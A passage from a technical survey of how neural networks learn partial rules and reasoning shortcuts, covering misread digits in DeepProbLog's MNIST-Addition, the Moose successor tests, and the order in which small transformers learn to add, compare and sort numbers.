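When $x_i$ is −1, this equals $(1-2\alpha)\,x_j$, but the correct answer is $-x_j$, so the sign is wrong whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.5. Without position embeddings, which mark where each token is, $\alpha$ averaged 0.55 and 0.47 in two of the eight arrangements tested. In those two, the average output on the missing inputs was close to zero, so the networks did not clearly favor either sign. In the other six arrangements, $\alpha$ was at most 0.15. With position embeddings, it never exceeded 0.17.

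The most important limit for this topic is that digits have ten values instead of two. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) found that when inputs with more than two values are coded as integers, random feature models and transformers may learn a rule of higher degree than necessary. In one example, the first input and the target were both always 1 in training, and a random feature model with a quadratic activation function learned $\tfrac{2}{5}x_1 + \tfrac{3}{5}$ instead of the constant 1. The minimum-degree prediction holds for random feature models when the values are equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, or when the random weights are very small.

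These theorems do not cover Zhang and colleagues' networks, which received digits as images or as learned lists of numbers. The minimum-degree account is therefore a proven explanation for some two-valued tasks and an analogy for pointer tasks with ten digits. In both the minimum-degree account and the logit results, the network learns a pattern that involves fewer inputs than the intended rule and applies it where it no longer holds.

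### Newer tests with two values

The experiments with missing digits date from 2021 and 2023 and used fairly small networks trained from scratch. In a recent follow-up to the two-valued tests, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (*Making Transformers Logical*, 2026) trained transformers on the product of two inputs, leaving out the pair $(-1,-1)$. In all five runs, the transformers scored 100% on the pairs they had seen and 0% on the missing one. On the majority vote, they averaged 60% on the missing cases, with large differences between runs, while the minimum-degree rule predicts 50%.

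In the first of these results, both values had appeared in both positions during training and only their combination was missing, yet the transformers got it wrong every time. Showing every digit in every position is therefore not always enough, because it also matters whether the remaining examples rule out simpler rules. Here, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ fits all three remaining pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' window task, no rule that gives each digit a numerical score and adds the scores can fit the remaining windows, because the answer starts again from 0 whenever the total reaches a multiple of ten.

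Ma and colleagues removed the failure by adding a trainable attention mask that favours the combination of inputs the target requires. All five runs with this mask scored 100% on the missing pair. A random mask with the same number of adjustable values made no difference. Setting the transformer's initial weights to produce the same attention pattern also made no difference, because training did not preserve the pattern. Transformers can therefore avoid the failure, but the designers had to know in advance which inputs belong together. That would be harder in a pointer task, where the relevant position changes from one input to the next.

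## Right sums from wrongly identified digits

When designers know the rule, they can also build it into the system so that the network only has to learn to identify the digits. DeepProbLog does this for addition. The addition is always right, but the network can still misidentify the digits, and some of these errors still produce the correct sum for every training example.

### How MNIST-Addition works

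DeepProbLog is a neuro-symbolic system, meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit rules. In its MNIST-Addition task, the only label for each pair of images is the sum of their digits, so the network has to learn from many sums which shapes are 3s and which are 5s.

DeepProbLog's network gives each image $x$ a probability $p_\theta(c \mid x)$ for every digit $c$ from 0 to 9. The logic program then goes through all pairs of digits that have a given sum $y$ and adds up their probabilities:

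$$p_\theta(y \mid x_1, x_2) = \sum_{c_1 + c_2 = y} p_\theta(c_1 \mid x_1)\, p_\theta(c_2 \mid x_2).$$

Nine ordered pairs of digits sum to 8, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0. Training makes the correct sums more probable, which it can only do by changing the digit probabilities.

If the training data include every pair of digits, the sums are enough to determine each digit. Only two 0s add up to 0, so the network can learn to recognise a 0 from pairs with that sum. If an image paired with a 0 has a sum of 5, that image must be a 5.

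With fewer digit pairs in training, a network can learn to give the right sums while misidentifying the digits. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) proved in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* that the training score is perfect exactly when the network gives probability only to digit pairs that add up to the labelled sum. The true digits always meet this condition, but other digits may too.

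Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give an example with only two training sums, 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2. A network that reads every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 0 and every 2 as a 1 gets both sums right. Given the new pair 1 and 2, it answers 1 instead of 3. If someone reused its digit readings for multiplication, 0 times 2 would come out as 1 instead of 0.

### The formal definition

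Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut in terms of the true digits $\mathbf{G}$ and the digits $\mathbf{C}$ that the network reports. Let $\mathcal{L}(p_\theta, \mathcal{D}, \mathsf{K})$ be the average log-probability that the system gives to the correct labels in the training set $\mathcal{D}$, with $\mathsf{K}$ standing for the built-in rule. A reasoning shortcut is a network for which

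$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta, \mathcal{D}, \mathsf{K}) = \max_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'}, \mathcal{D}, \mathsf{K}) \quad \text{and} \quad p_\theta(\mathbf{C} \mid \mathbf{X}) \not\equiv p^*(\mathbf{G} \mid \mathbf{X}),$$

where $p^*(\mathbf{G} \mid \mathbf{X})$ gives the true digits for the images $\mathbf{X}$. The first condition says that the training score is already as high as it can be, which excludes networks that only need more training. The second says that the network does not report the true digits for every input.

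Some reasoning shortcuts are not partial rules. A partial rule must give a wrong final answer for at least one possible input, as the network in the two-sum example does. But a network that processed both images together and labeled them 4 and 4 whenever they showed 3 and 5 would still get the sum right every time. Its error could be found only by checking the digits it reported.

### Four sums and six solutions

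The continual-learning paper by Marconato and colleagues has a larger example with four training sums: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. Write $c_0$ for the digit that the network reports when it sees a 0, and so on. A perfect training score then requires

$$c_0 + c_6 = 6, \qquad c_4 + c_6 = 10, \qquad c_2 + c_8 = 10, \qquad c_4 + c_8 = 12.$$

These are four equations with five unknowns, so one value remains free. If $c_6 = t$, then

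$$c_0 = 6 - t, \qquad c_4 = 10 - t, \qquad c_8 = 2 + t, \qquad c_2 = 8 - t.$$

All five values must lie between 0 and 9. The limit on $c_0$ requires $t$ to be at most 6, and the limit on $c_4$ requires it to be at least 1. Six solutions remain, and only $t = 6$ is the intended one. The last two columns of the table show the system's answers for two pairs that were not in training.

| $t$ | $c_0$ | $c_2$ | $c_4$ | $c_6$ | $c_8$ | Answer for 0 and 8 | Answer for 0 and 4 |
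|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (intended) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 14 |

In the solution with $t = 1$, the network misreads every even digit as odd and still gets all four sums right. Marconato and colleagues report that DeepProbLog learns a shortcut of this kind in practice. The training set contains no odd digits, so the network's outputs for them are arbitrary.

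### Which unseen pairs reveal the error

All six solutions give the correct sum for 0 and 8, although that pair was not in the training set. With each step down the table, the values for 0, 2 and 4 rise by one and the values for 6 and 8 fall by one. Every training pair has one digit from each group, so the changes cancel. They also cancel for 0 and 8 and for 2 and 6, the only unseen pairs with one digit from each group. A test on just these two new pairs would therefore give a perfect score to a network that might have misidentified all five digits.

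The same result follows from the equation for additive rules in an earlier section. Any rule that adds one score per digit must satisfy

$$f(0,8) = f(0,6) + f(4,8) - f(4,6) = 6 + 12 - 10 = 8.$$

The three training sums on the right already determine the answer for 0 and 8, whatever the individual scores are. Testing that pair therefore provides no new information about the digits.

For 0 and 4, both values rise together, so the system's answer is $16 - 2t$, which equals 4 only when $t = 6$. The five digits form 15 unordered pairs, counting pairs of the same digit. Four are in the training set. Of the other 11, two can never reveal the shortcut and nine always do.

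Those nine include every pair of identical digits. If the training set also contained two 0s with the label 0, then $2c_0 = 0$, and the other four values would follow from the equations. Two 8s with the label 16, or a 0 and a 4 with the label 4, would work equally well. But the extra pair only helps identify digits that other training pairs connect to it. Adding 1 + 1 = 2 would identify the 1s but still leave six solutions for the even digits.

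A small range of sums can be enough to identify all the digits involved. In MNAdd-Seq, another task from the same paper, the system trains in nine stages, first on all pairs that sum to 0 or 1, then on all pairs that sum to 2 or 3, and so on up to 16 or 17. Each stage includes a pair of identical digits, from which the other digits can be worked out. For the sums 8 and 9, for example, 4 + 4 = 8 identifies the 4s, then 4 + 5 = 9 identifies the 5s, 3 + 5 = 8 identifies the 3s, and so on to 0 and 9. No consistent misreading of the digits gives the right sums in any stage. DeepProbLog's problem with this task is instead that its network forgets the small digits, which no longer appear once the sums become large.

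The network's confidence doesn't reveal the problem either. DeepProbLog computes the probabilities for each image separately, so splitting probability between two solutions lowers its training score. Suppose the network is evenly split between $t = 6$ and $t = 5$, and gives a 0 equal chances of being 0 or 1 and a 6 equal chances of being 6 or 5. Both solutions produce the sum 6, but the system also puts 25% of its probability on 0 and 5 and 25% on 1 and 6, which have the wrong sums. To give the correct sum a probability of 100%, it has to assign a single value to each image. *Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general pattern in which systems that treat the hidden quantities as independent become highly confident in one arbitrary solution when the data allow several.

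### Counting shortcuts before training

The six solutions came from the rule and the list of training pairs alone, without any images or any network. In the paper that defines reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues prove a general formula for such counts. Let $\alpha$ be a way of turning the true digits $\mathbf{g}$ into reported digits, and let $\beta$ be the rule that turns digits into a label. The number of solutions is

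$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(\mathbf{g})) = \beta(\mathbf{g})\ \text{for every digit combination } \mathbf{g} \text{ in training}\}.$$

The term in the sum is 1 when $\alpha$ gives the correct label for every training combination and 0 otherwise. The total always includes the intended solution, so the number of shortcuts is one less than the total. The formula assumes that each image determines its digit and that the digits determine the label. The rsbench collection, from which *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* takes its arithmetic tasks, includes a program, count-rss, that counts shortcuts this way.

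Four factors determine the count: the rule, the digit combinations in training, the training objective and the design of the network. The last of these can matter enormously. The count of six assumes that the network reads each image by itself and always reports the same value for the same digit. A network that looks at both images together could choose any pair with the right sum for each training combination. There are seven pairs with a sum of 6, nine with a sum of 10 and seven with a sum of 12, which gives

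$$7 \times 9 \times 9 \times 7 = 3{,}969$$

solutions for the same four sums.

For a network of this kind, more combinations don't help. When the training data cover every combination, the number of solutions is, according to the formula of Marconato, Teso and Passerini,

$$\prod_{y} |S_y|^{|S_y|},$$

where $S_y$ is the set of digit combinations with label $y$. For the sums of two digits, this comes to about $5 \times 10^{78}$. A network that reads each image by itself has exactly one solution on the same data, because the pairs of identical digits settle every value. A separate network for each position also has only one. It could in principle shift all the left-hand values up by one and all the right-hand values down by one, but then a 9 on the left would need the value 10.

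The same short paper tested a task with three binary digits, labelled by whether the number of 1s is odd. Each of the two labels fits four combinations, so there are $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ solutions. DeepProbLog, using a network that processed all three digits together, learned a shortcut. It learned another when the training objective also required that the input could be reconstructed from the reported digits, which leaves 576 solutions.

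These numbers count the solutions that exist and don't measure how likely training is to find each one. A count of one is a strong result, because a network of that design with a perfect training score must then have identified the digits correctly. A high count is weaker evidence, since training could still favour the intended solution.

### When the network must also learn the rule

Building in the addition removes most of the possible solutions, which can be checked with the four training sums. Suppose the network still reads each image by itself, but a second component has to learn the answer for each pair of reported digits. The second component can store any table of answers, so training fails only if the network reports the same pair of digits for two image pairs with different sums. To avoid that, the network has to give 4 a different value from 0 and from 2, and 6 a different value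 from 8.

There are 100,000 ways to assign a value from 0 to 9 to each of the five digits. The number that meet these requirements is

$$10 \times 9 \times 9 \times 10 \times 9 = 72{,}900.$$

With addition built in, it was six.

Training on all 100 pairs doesn't solve this problem. The network could assign the ten digit names in any of $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways, and the second component could learn a table to match. If the network labels every 3 as 7 and every 5 as 2, the table only needs to map 7 and 2 to 8. Such a system would give the correct sum for every pair, including pairs in new handwriting, but anyone who used the reported digits to understand an answer or do another task would be misled.

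### Misread digits when no combination is missing

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* tested systems that learned sums and products from every combination. Like DeepProbLog, these systems had the rule built in. The researchers trained them with ten random seeds for each task, and in the main experiment one small convolutional network read both images. They counted a test pair as a shortcut when a system gave the right answer but got at least one digit wrong.

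They found 94, or 9.4 per seed, and the product was 0 in all of them. None occurred with sums. When they repeated the experiment with a separate network for each position, they found 101 in the product task, again only where the product was 0, so sharing the network made little difference.

The 94 shortcuts are errors on individual test pairs, not networks that had learned the wrong digits. The published totals are consistent with testing each model on 2,000 pairs, with every ordered pair of digits equally common. In that case, 3,800 of the 20,000 product tests would have had the answer 0, and the shared networks misread a digit without affecting the answer in about 2.5% of those 3,800.

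Arithmetic explains why the errors occurred there. If a system misreads one digit of a sum, the sum changes, so a correct answer requires two errors that cancel. The same is true of products, unless one of the digits is 0. A system that reads 0 and 5 as 0 and 7 still answers 0. The training objective provides no correction in this case either, because the probability of a product of 0 is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - p_\theta(0 \mid x_1)\bigr)\bigl(1 - p_\theta(0 \mid x_2)\bigr).$$

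If the network is certain that the first image is a 0, this equals 1 however it classifies the second, so the network has to learn the second digit from other pairs. When the researchers changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the errors moved with it.

The paper is mainly about symmetries, which are ways of exchanging the values at each position that turn every solution for a given answer into another solution. For a sum of 8, such exchanges can turn any solution into any other. For a product of 0, they can turn 0 and 5 into 0 and 7, but not into 0 and 0, because either digit of that pair could change without affecting the product. About 70% of the errors were ones that an exchange can produce. The rest must have involved something else, such as mistaking the second digit for another 0.

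When both positions share a network, any exchange of digits applies equally to both, so it can't turn two identical digits into two different ones, such as 4 + 4 into 3 + 5, even though both sums equal 8. The paper flags twelve answers as ambiguous for this reason. Judging by a count of the possibilities, these are probably the even sums from 2 to 16 and the products 4, 9, 16 and 36. Despite the ambiguity, the networks made no errors on any of them.

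The researchers also estimated how many errors chance would produce by simulating independent misreadings, using each model's rates of confusing one digit with another. The simulated errors were concentrated in the same place as the real ones, but there were only 6.2 per seed, compared with 9.4 in the real models. The real models made more errors than the simulation in all ten seeds. The researchers attribute this excess, which the arithmetic does not explain, to training.

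A simpler possibility is that a few badly written digits happened to appear next to 0s in the test set. The network read each image by itself, so a neighboring digit could not have affected how it read an image. All the models used the same test set, so those few badly written digits could have raised the count for all ten seeds. A second test set with new pairings would show whether the excess is real.

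### Successor pairs held out of training

The *Moose* paper tests whether correct digit identification carries over to pairs missing from training. Moose turns an ontology, a formal list of concepts and relations, into a circuit that computes how well a network's digit probabilities fit the known facts. Each input is two MNIST images, and the second digit is the successor of the first, with 0 following 9. The system is given this rule and one to three facts about whether the digits are prime or composite, but no digit labels.

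Mashkova and colleagues trained only on pairs that start with an even digit, such as 0 then 1 and 2 then 3. They tested on pairs that start with an odd digit, such as 1 then 2 and 9 then 0. All ten digits appeared in training. A second version used the relation "two more than", again with some pairs held out. The table gives the percentage of digits each method identified correctly, averaged over 20 seeds. The columns for trained pairs show results on new images of those pairs.

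| Method | Successor, held-out pairs | Successor, trained pairs | Two more, held-out pairs | Two more, trained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moose | 71.7 | 68.5 | 59.5 | 57.4 |
| Independent | 58.2 | 60.5 | 55.1 | 71.0 |
| NeSyDM | 13.5 | 59.4 | 25.4 | 71.2 |

Moose did about as well on held-out pairs as on trained ones. On the successor task, NeSyDM, which predicts the hidden digits jointly instead of treating them as independent, dropped almost to the 10% expected from guessing. The scores for Independent, which the paper describes as a baseline without logical structure, are hard to interpret because a baseline with the same name identified only 8.8% of digits in the paper's main successor experiment.

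Mashkova and colleagues attribute Moose's result to its circuit, which handles familiar and unfamiliar pairs in the same way. But the held-out pairs are new combinations that also put each digit in a new position. In training, the first digit was always even and the second always odd, and the test reverses this. In the "two more than" version, too, every digit in the held-out pairs is in a position it never had in training. The position makes no difference to a network that reads each image separately. A method that predicts both digits together can learn which digits belong in which position, much like the perceptron that never reported a 7 at the bottom right. NeSyDM may have failed for that reason or because the combinations were new, and this test can't separate the two.

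Moose's score of about 70% also needs explaining, because networks can learn to read MNIST digits almost perfectly. A reasoning shortcut in the training data may be part of the explanation. The pairs 4 then 5 and 6 then 7 both consist of a composite number followed by a prime. With only even starting digits, no training pair links the digits in either pair to any other digit. A network could therefore swap 4 with 6 and 5 with 7, misreading four of the ten digits, without contradicting any fact. Training on odd starting digits as well would rule this out, because 5 would then have to come just before 6.

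The test therefore measures whether a system identifies digits as accurately in unfamiliar pairs as in familiar ones. It does not measure whether the system can tell that one digit follows another, because the input includes that fact. Moose could get a stable score by identifying digits correctly or by misidentifying them in the same way everywhere.

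## Partial rules in addition, comparison and sorting of written numbers

In tasks with written numbers, the network receives each digit as a token, so it doesn't have to learn to read handwriting, and its errors come from how it combines the digits. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add, multiply, compare and sort such numbers, and tracked which parts of each task the networks had learned at each stage. The networks learned several partial rules before they reached high scores. Some of these rules disappeared within a few hundred training steps, but one kind of error remained at the end of training.

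The transformers had six layers and about 10.6 million parameters (weights), which started at random values. They produced each answer one token at a time. In the addition task, they added four numbers between 0 and 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, and trained on a million examples. In a second version, the answer started with the units digit, so 1740 became 0471. This order matches the method children learn at school, in which the units digit needs no carry and each later digit needs only the digits in its own column and the carry from the column before it.

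### Learning to add from the leading digit down

The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units, whether the answer started with the thousands or the units. One would expect them to learn the units digit first, especially when the answer starts with it. Training took longer with units-first answers.

The networks learned the digits in the same order when Zhao and colleagues scrambled the output digits in other ways, reversed the digits of the input numbers or changed the random seed. With two other methods of encoding position, the networks again started with the highest digit, but they still had not learned the units digit after more than two million steps. A network with attention in both directions also learned the higher digits first, though it later predicted the units digit more accurately than the tens digit.

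Studies of two-number addition are less consistent. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) supports the result, reporting that transformers adding numbers of up to four digits learned the leading digit of the sum first, although it came last in the output. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), which used five-digit numbers, concludes from its training curves that the network learned each digit of the answer independently. That fits *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2024), which described a one-layer transformer that computed the digits in separate parallel streams.

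Halfway through training, a network that adds four numbers follows a partial rule that gets the size of the answer roughly right. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the predicted totals from the correct ones and found that the errors were roughly normally distributed around zero. Their plots cover errors of up to 800 in either direction for steps 1,000 to 1,800, but only up to 20 for steps 60,000 to 64,000. The researchers compare the network's behavior to a numerical approximation that keeps improving. The bell shape alone is weak evidence for this comparison, because a network that got the thousands digit right and picked the other three at random would also make small errors more often than large ones.

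### Why the leading digit comes first

Zhao and colleagues explain the order with mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero exactly when the two are independent. Write the first input number as $a_1a_2a_3$ and the answer as $e_0e_1e_2e_3$, so that $e_0$ is the thousands digit. Let $c_{i-1}$ be the carry from column $i$ into the next column up. For numbers drawn uniformly at random, their Theorem 3.1 gives

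$$I(a_1; e_0) > 0, \qquad I(a_i; e_j) = 0\ \text{for } j > 0, \qquad I(a_i; e_i \mid c_{i-1}) > 0\ \text{for } i = 1, 2, 3.$$

The first inequality means that a single input digit helps predict the leading digit of the answer. By calculation, the four numbers add up to 2,000 or more about 19% of the time if the first number is below 100, and about 81% of the time if it is 900 or more. A simple rule that adds only the four hundreds digits and assumes the most likely carry gives the right thousands digit for about 94% of random problems.

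The other digits of the answer offer no such starting point. If one digit in the units column is known and the other three are random, the last digit of the sum is equally likely to be any of the ten digits. The same is true if three are known and only the fourth is random. A network therefore has to combine all four digits correctly before it can predict the last digit better than chance, much as it has to multiply both inputs in the two-valued tasks of Abbe and colleagues.

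The third part of the theorem shows how a network can learn the answer's digits from the highest to the lowest. If the total is below 1,000, there is no carry out of the hundreds column, so when the first number's hundreds digit is 9, the answer's must be 9 too. The input digit is informative only when the network has the value of this carry. The carry is the same as the answer's thousands digit, so a network that can predict the thousands digit already has it. The lower carries do not appear in the answer, but a network has to compute the carry out of the tens column to get the hundreds digit right, and it can then use that carry to predict the tens digit.

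During training, the mutual information between the input digits and the network's predictions rose to the level in the data as the error for each digit fell. This would happen under almost any explanation, because a network that predicts a digit correctly also reproduces that digit's correlations with the input. The theorem's match with the learning order is better evidence.

The networks also multiplied numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, and they learned the product from both ends at once. This may be because, unlike in addition, a single input digit is informative at the low end too. If either number ends in 0, so does the product.

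### Disrupting one digit of the answer

If lower digits depend on higher ones during training, a network that can't learn the leading digit should have trouble with the rest. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing one digit of every training answer with a random digit. In a second test, they kept the correct answers but left one digit out of the training objective, so the network received no feedback on it.

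| Disrupted digit | Answer starts with | Method | Effect on the other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | Units | Random digit | No lower digit learned |
| Thousands | Units | No feedback | No lower digit learned |
| Thousands | Thousands | Random digit | No lower digit learned |
| Hundreds | Units | Random digit | Units not learned, tens only partly |
| Hundreds | Units | No feedback | Units and tens not learned, thousands only partly |
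| Hundreds | Thousands | Random digit | Tens and units learned about five times more slowly |
| Tens | Units | Random digit | Units, hundreds and thousands learned |
| Units | Units | Random digit | All higher digits learned |

When the thousands digit was random, the error rate for most lower digits was still around 90% after 400,000 steps, which is no better than guessing. The random labels cannot be the main reason, because the network failed in the same way when the labels were correct but it got no feedback on the leading digit.

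The network had enough data to learn the units digit without help. That digit depends on four input digits, which have 10,000 combinations, so each combination appears about 100 times in a million examples. A lookup table of these combinations would have given the correct units digit, but the network did not learn one.

The network learned the units digit even though the tens digit above it was random, which looks like an exception. It may have learned the carry from the units column through the hundreds digit instead, since the hundreds digit sometimes depends on that carry, for example when the tens digits add up to 9. The experiments show a strong dependence on the leading digit and a less consistent one on the digits below it.

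### Comparing two numbers

To compare 5293 with 5241, one looks for the first position where the digits differ, here the tens, and ignores the digits after it. If no digits differ, the numbers are equal. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to answer ">", "<" or "=" for pairs of four-digit numbers.

Only about 1% of random pairs share their first two digits, so random pairs would hardly test the later steps. A rule that compared only the first two digits and guessed when they matched would be right about 99.4% of the time. The researchers therefore used five equal groups of pairs, whose numbers shared at least their first 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 digits. Accuracy on new pairs improved in all five groups at about the same time, so the network did not learn the positions one after another.

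Zhao and colleagues also tested the network on contrast pairs, which differ in exactly one digit, such as 9157 and 1157. On pairs that differ only in the thousands digit, the error was low for the first 200 steps, rose between steps 200 and 500, and then fell. They attribute the rise to the network learning when to answer "=". Matching digits are a sign of equality, and three of the four digits match in these pairs. The error followed a similar pattern with two other random seeds.

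The thousands digit was the most vulnerable because very few training pairs differ only in that digit. Based on the sampling method, about 9,000 of the 45,000 training pairs differ only in the units digit, 900 only in the tens, 90 only in the hundreds and 8 only in the thousands. Among pairs whose last three digits match, about 10,000 are equal and only those 8 are not. The partial rule "answer '=' if the last three digits match" is therefore almost perfect on the training data, but wrong on every contrast pair for the thousands digit. Nobody has shown that the network followed exactly this rule, but training would have penalized it very little.

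### Sorting numbers of different lengths

Sorting adds a first step, comparing the lengths of the numbers. A number with fewer digits is smaller, so only numbers of the same length need a digit-by-digit comparison. The networks had to put four numbers of three or four digits in ascending order. They first learned the lengths of the numbers in the output, which determine where the commas go. They then learned to order the digits in all four positions at roughly the same time, with the last position somewhat later.

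For a while, the networks compared digits without considering the numbers' length. In one test, three numbers had three digits and the fourth had four digits but began with a lower digit, as in 2774, 524, 996 and 875. The smallest number is 524, but many outputs started with a 2. This error peaked at 78% after 150 steps. In a second test, where the numbers shared their first digit and the misleading digit came second, the error peaked at 54%. With the misleading digit in third place, the peak was 39%. All three error rates fell as training continued.

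Zhao and colleagues describe this as competition between skills. They point out that a network trained only on four-digit numbers reached 80% accuracy on the first digit after 130 steps, while one that also had to handle different lengths needed 310. But the second network may have been slower simply because mixed lengths make the task harder.

A partial rule can last much longer if the training data rarely contradict it. When the researchers drew all four numbers at random from 0 to 9999, the network soon sorted such numbers perfectly. But when the numbers shared their first three digits, its accuracy on the last digit stayed at about 70%. When the four numbers had one, two, three and four digits respectively, its accuracy stayed below 10%. Only about two in 100,000 random examples have four different lengths, and only about 0.5% contain two four-digit numbers with the same first three digits,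 so an ordinary test set would almost never reveal either weakness.

### Outputs that splice two numbers together

Some wrong answers contained numbers that were not in the input. Given 1000, 6589, 6682 and 9999, a network might swap the last digits of the two middle numbers and output 6582 and 6689. It might also change only one of them, so that one last digit appeared twice and the other was missing. Zhao and colleagues call both kinds mixing errors. The errors that repeated a digit gradually disappeared during training, but the swaps did not.

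In this example, the hundreds digits and the units digits have opposite orders, because 5 is smaller than 6 but 9 is larger than 2. Near the end of training, the network spliced numbers in 6.63% of such cases. When both pairs of digits had the same order, as with 6582 and 6689, the rate was 3.61%. The total error rate on the ordinary test set was 1.7%. The researchers sampled each output token from the network's probabilities, with a bias towards likelier tokens, and this sampling may account for some of the errors in both groups.

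A network that sorted each column of digits separately would produce exactly these splices, because it would put 2 before 9 in the units column even when the larger number ends in 2. But further tests count against this explanation. In those tests, the first and last numbers were again 1000 and 9999, and only the middle two varied.

| Middle numbers | Same thousands digit | Same tens digit | Spliced outputs |
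|---|---|---|---|
| 6589 and 6682 | Yes | Yes | 6.63% |
| 6589 and 7682 | No | Yes | 3.61% |
| 6589 and 6672 | Yes | No | 0.0% |
| 6589 and 5672 | No | No | 0.0% |

Sorting by column would turn 6589 and 6672 into 6572 and 6689, but the network made no such errors. It spliced numbers only when their tens digits matched. A more likely explanation is that the network loses track of which number it is copying. If both numbers have an 8 in the tens place, it may write the 8 and then copy the units digit from the wrong number. The order of the units digits may affect which one it copies. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues studied the networks' outputs and not their internal workings.

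### Addition tests with unusual numbers

For addition, the researchers trained separate networks on sums of two, three and four numbers. They kept only the networks that got more than 97% of ordinary problems right and tested them on three unusual kinds. In the "hard carry" test, every column produced the largest possible carry. In the second test, the numbers shared their first two digits, as in 314 + 316 + 311 + 319. In the third, the sum was within 2 of a multiple of 1,000.

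| Test | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard carry | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Shared first two digits | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Sum near a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

Accuracy fell as the number of inputs rose, but it stayed high. If a network scored just over 97% on ordinary problems, 95% is a small drop and 97.07% may be no drop. The test problems also become rarer as more numbers are added. A count shows that about 13% of random two-number problems meet the hard-carry condition, compared with about 0.01% of four-number problems. A four-number network would have seen about 100 such cases among a million examples, yet it got 95% of the hard-carry test problems right.

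These networks had therefore learned a rule much closer to the intended one than the copying and comparison shortcuts in other digit tasks, which fail on nearly every conflict case. They learned the digits in an unusual order, but that alone doesn't make the final rule wrong. The order matters most when training stops early or the training data give too little information about the leading digit.

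### Larger models and written-out working

Larger networks, with 20 million and 100 million parameters, also learned the thousands digit first and the rest in the same order, but they needed more steps than the small one. Zhao and colleagues also trained Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model already trained on ordinary text. At first it got every four-number sum wrong. After 200,000 steps of further training it still made some mistakes, but it too had learned the leading digit first.

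The researchers then had small networks write out some of their working. In the shorter format, the network split the numbers by column before giving the total:

$$349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 100(3+1+3+9) + 10(4+0+8+0) + 1(9+2+2+7) = 1740.$$

The longer format added a line with the sum of each column, here $100(16) + 10(12) + 1(20)$. Ordinary training took about 60,000 steps, the shorter format 10,000 and the longer one 1,000. The learning order stayed the same with the shorter format, but with the longer one the network learned the thousands digit first, as before, and then the other three almost together.

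Zhao and colleagues conclude that writing out the working does not remove the problem. This is a fair conclusion about which digit comes first, but the sixtyfold reduction in training time suggests that the column sums made the task much easier.

The researchers also looked for similar errors in language models from 2024 with up to nine billion parameters. They added clauses to school word problems so that the models had to sum more numbers. The models sometimes counted an item twice or left one out, which the researchers compare to the splicing errors in sorting. They present this as a similarity in behaviour, not as evidence of a shared mechanism. In other cases the models simply added wrongly, for instance giving 32 instead of 28 for 4+3+2+1+5+3+4+6.

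### Small transformers that learn to add exactly

Very small transformers can learn to add two numbers with no errors on large tests. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a public contest to find the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The test uses 10,000 random pairs and ten special cases, and the code around the network is not allowed to handle digits or carries. The smallest trained network on the contest's list has 62 parameters and scored 100%. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), a self-published report with the AI model Claude as co-author, describes a 57-parameter network that got all 10,010 problems right.

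The contest also lists networks whose designers set the weights by hand. The smallest has 10 parameters, and *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a design with five. Such designs prove that a transformer can represent addition, but not that training would find those weights.

There are $10^{20}$ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, so the trained networks can't have memorised the answers. But random pairs are a weak test of long carries. A carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens in one column in ten. A rule that lost every carry after three such columns would still score about 99.7% on random pairs. The special cases are therefore important, because they include the longest possible carries. For the same reason, a score of 10,010 out of 10,010 is much better evidence of an exact method than 99.9% would be.

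Zarechnev's training conditions were very different from those of Zhao and colleagues. The network always received ten digits per number, units first, and digits in the same column shared a position code. Training began with short numbers and many long-carry problems, and the share of long-carry problems then decreased on a fixed schedule. Only about one run in ten succeeded with fewer of these problems and a less stable schedule, while all three runs of a slightly larger version succeeded with the new schedule. Three runs are too few to establish a 100% success rate, but the contrast suggests that the choice of training examples mattered a great deal.

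Outputting the units digit first can't explain the success on its own, since it slowed down Zhao and colleagues' networks. Adding two numbers instead of four is probably more important. The units digit of a two-number sum depends on two digits, which have 100 possible combinations, while that of a four-number sum depends on four digits, which have 10,000. Zhao and colleagues' two-number networks were nearly perfect on the hard-carry test.

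A network can also turn a long sum into a series of two-number sums. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, trained transformers with about 63 million parameters to write a running total after each number. For 57 + 48 + 96, the network writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, each with its digits reversed. One set of position codes shows which digits belong to the same column, and another shows which number to add next.

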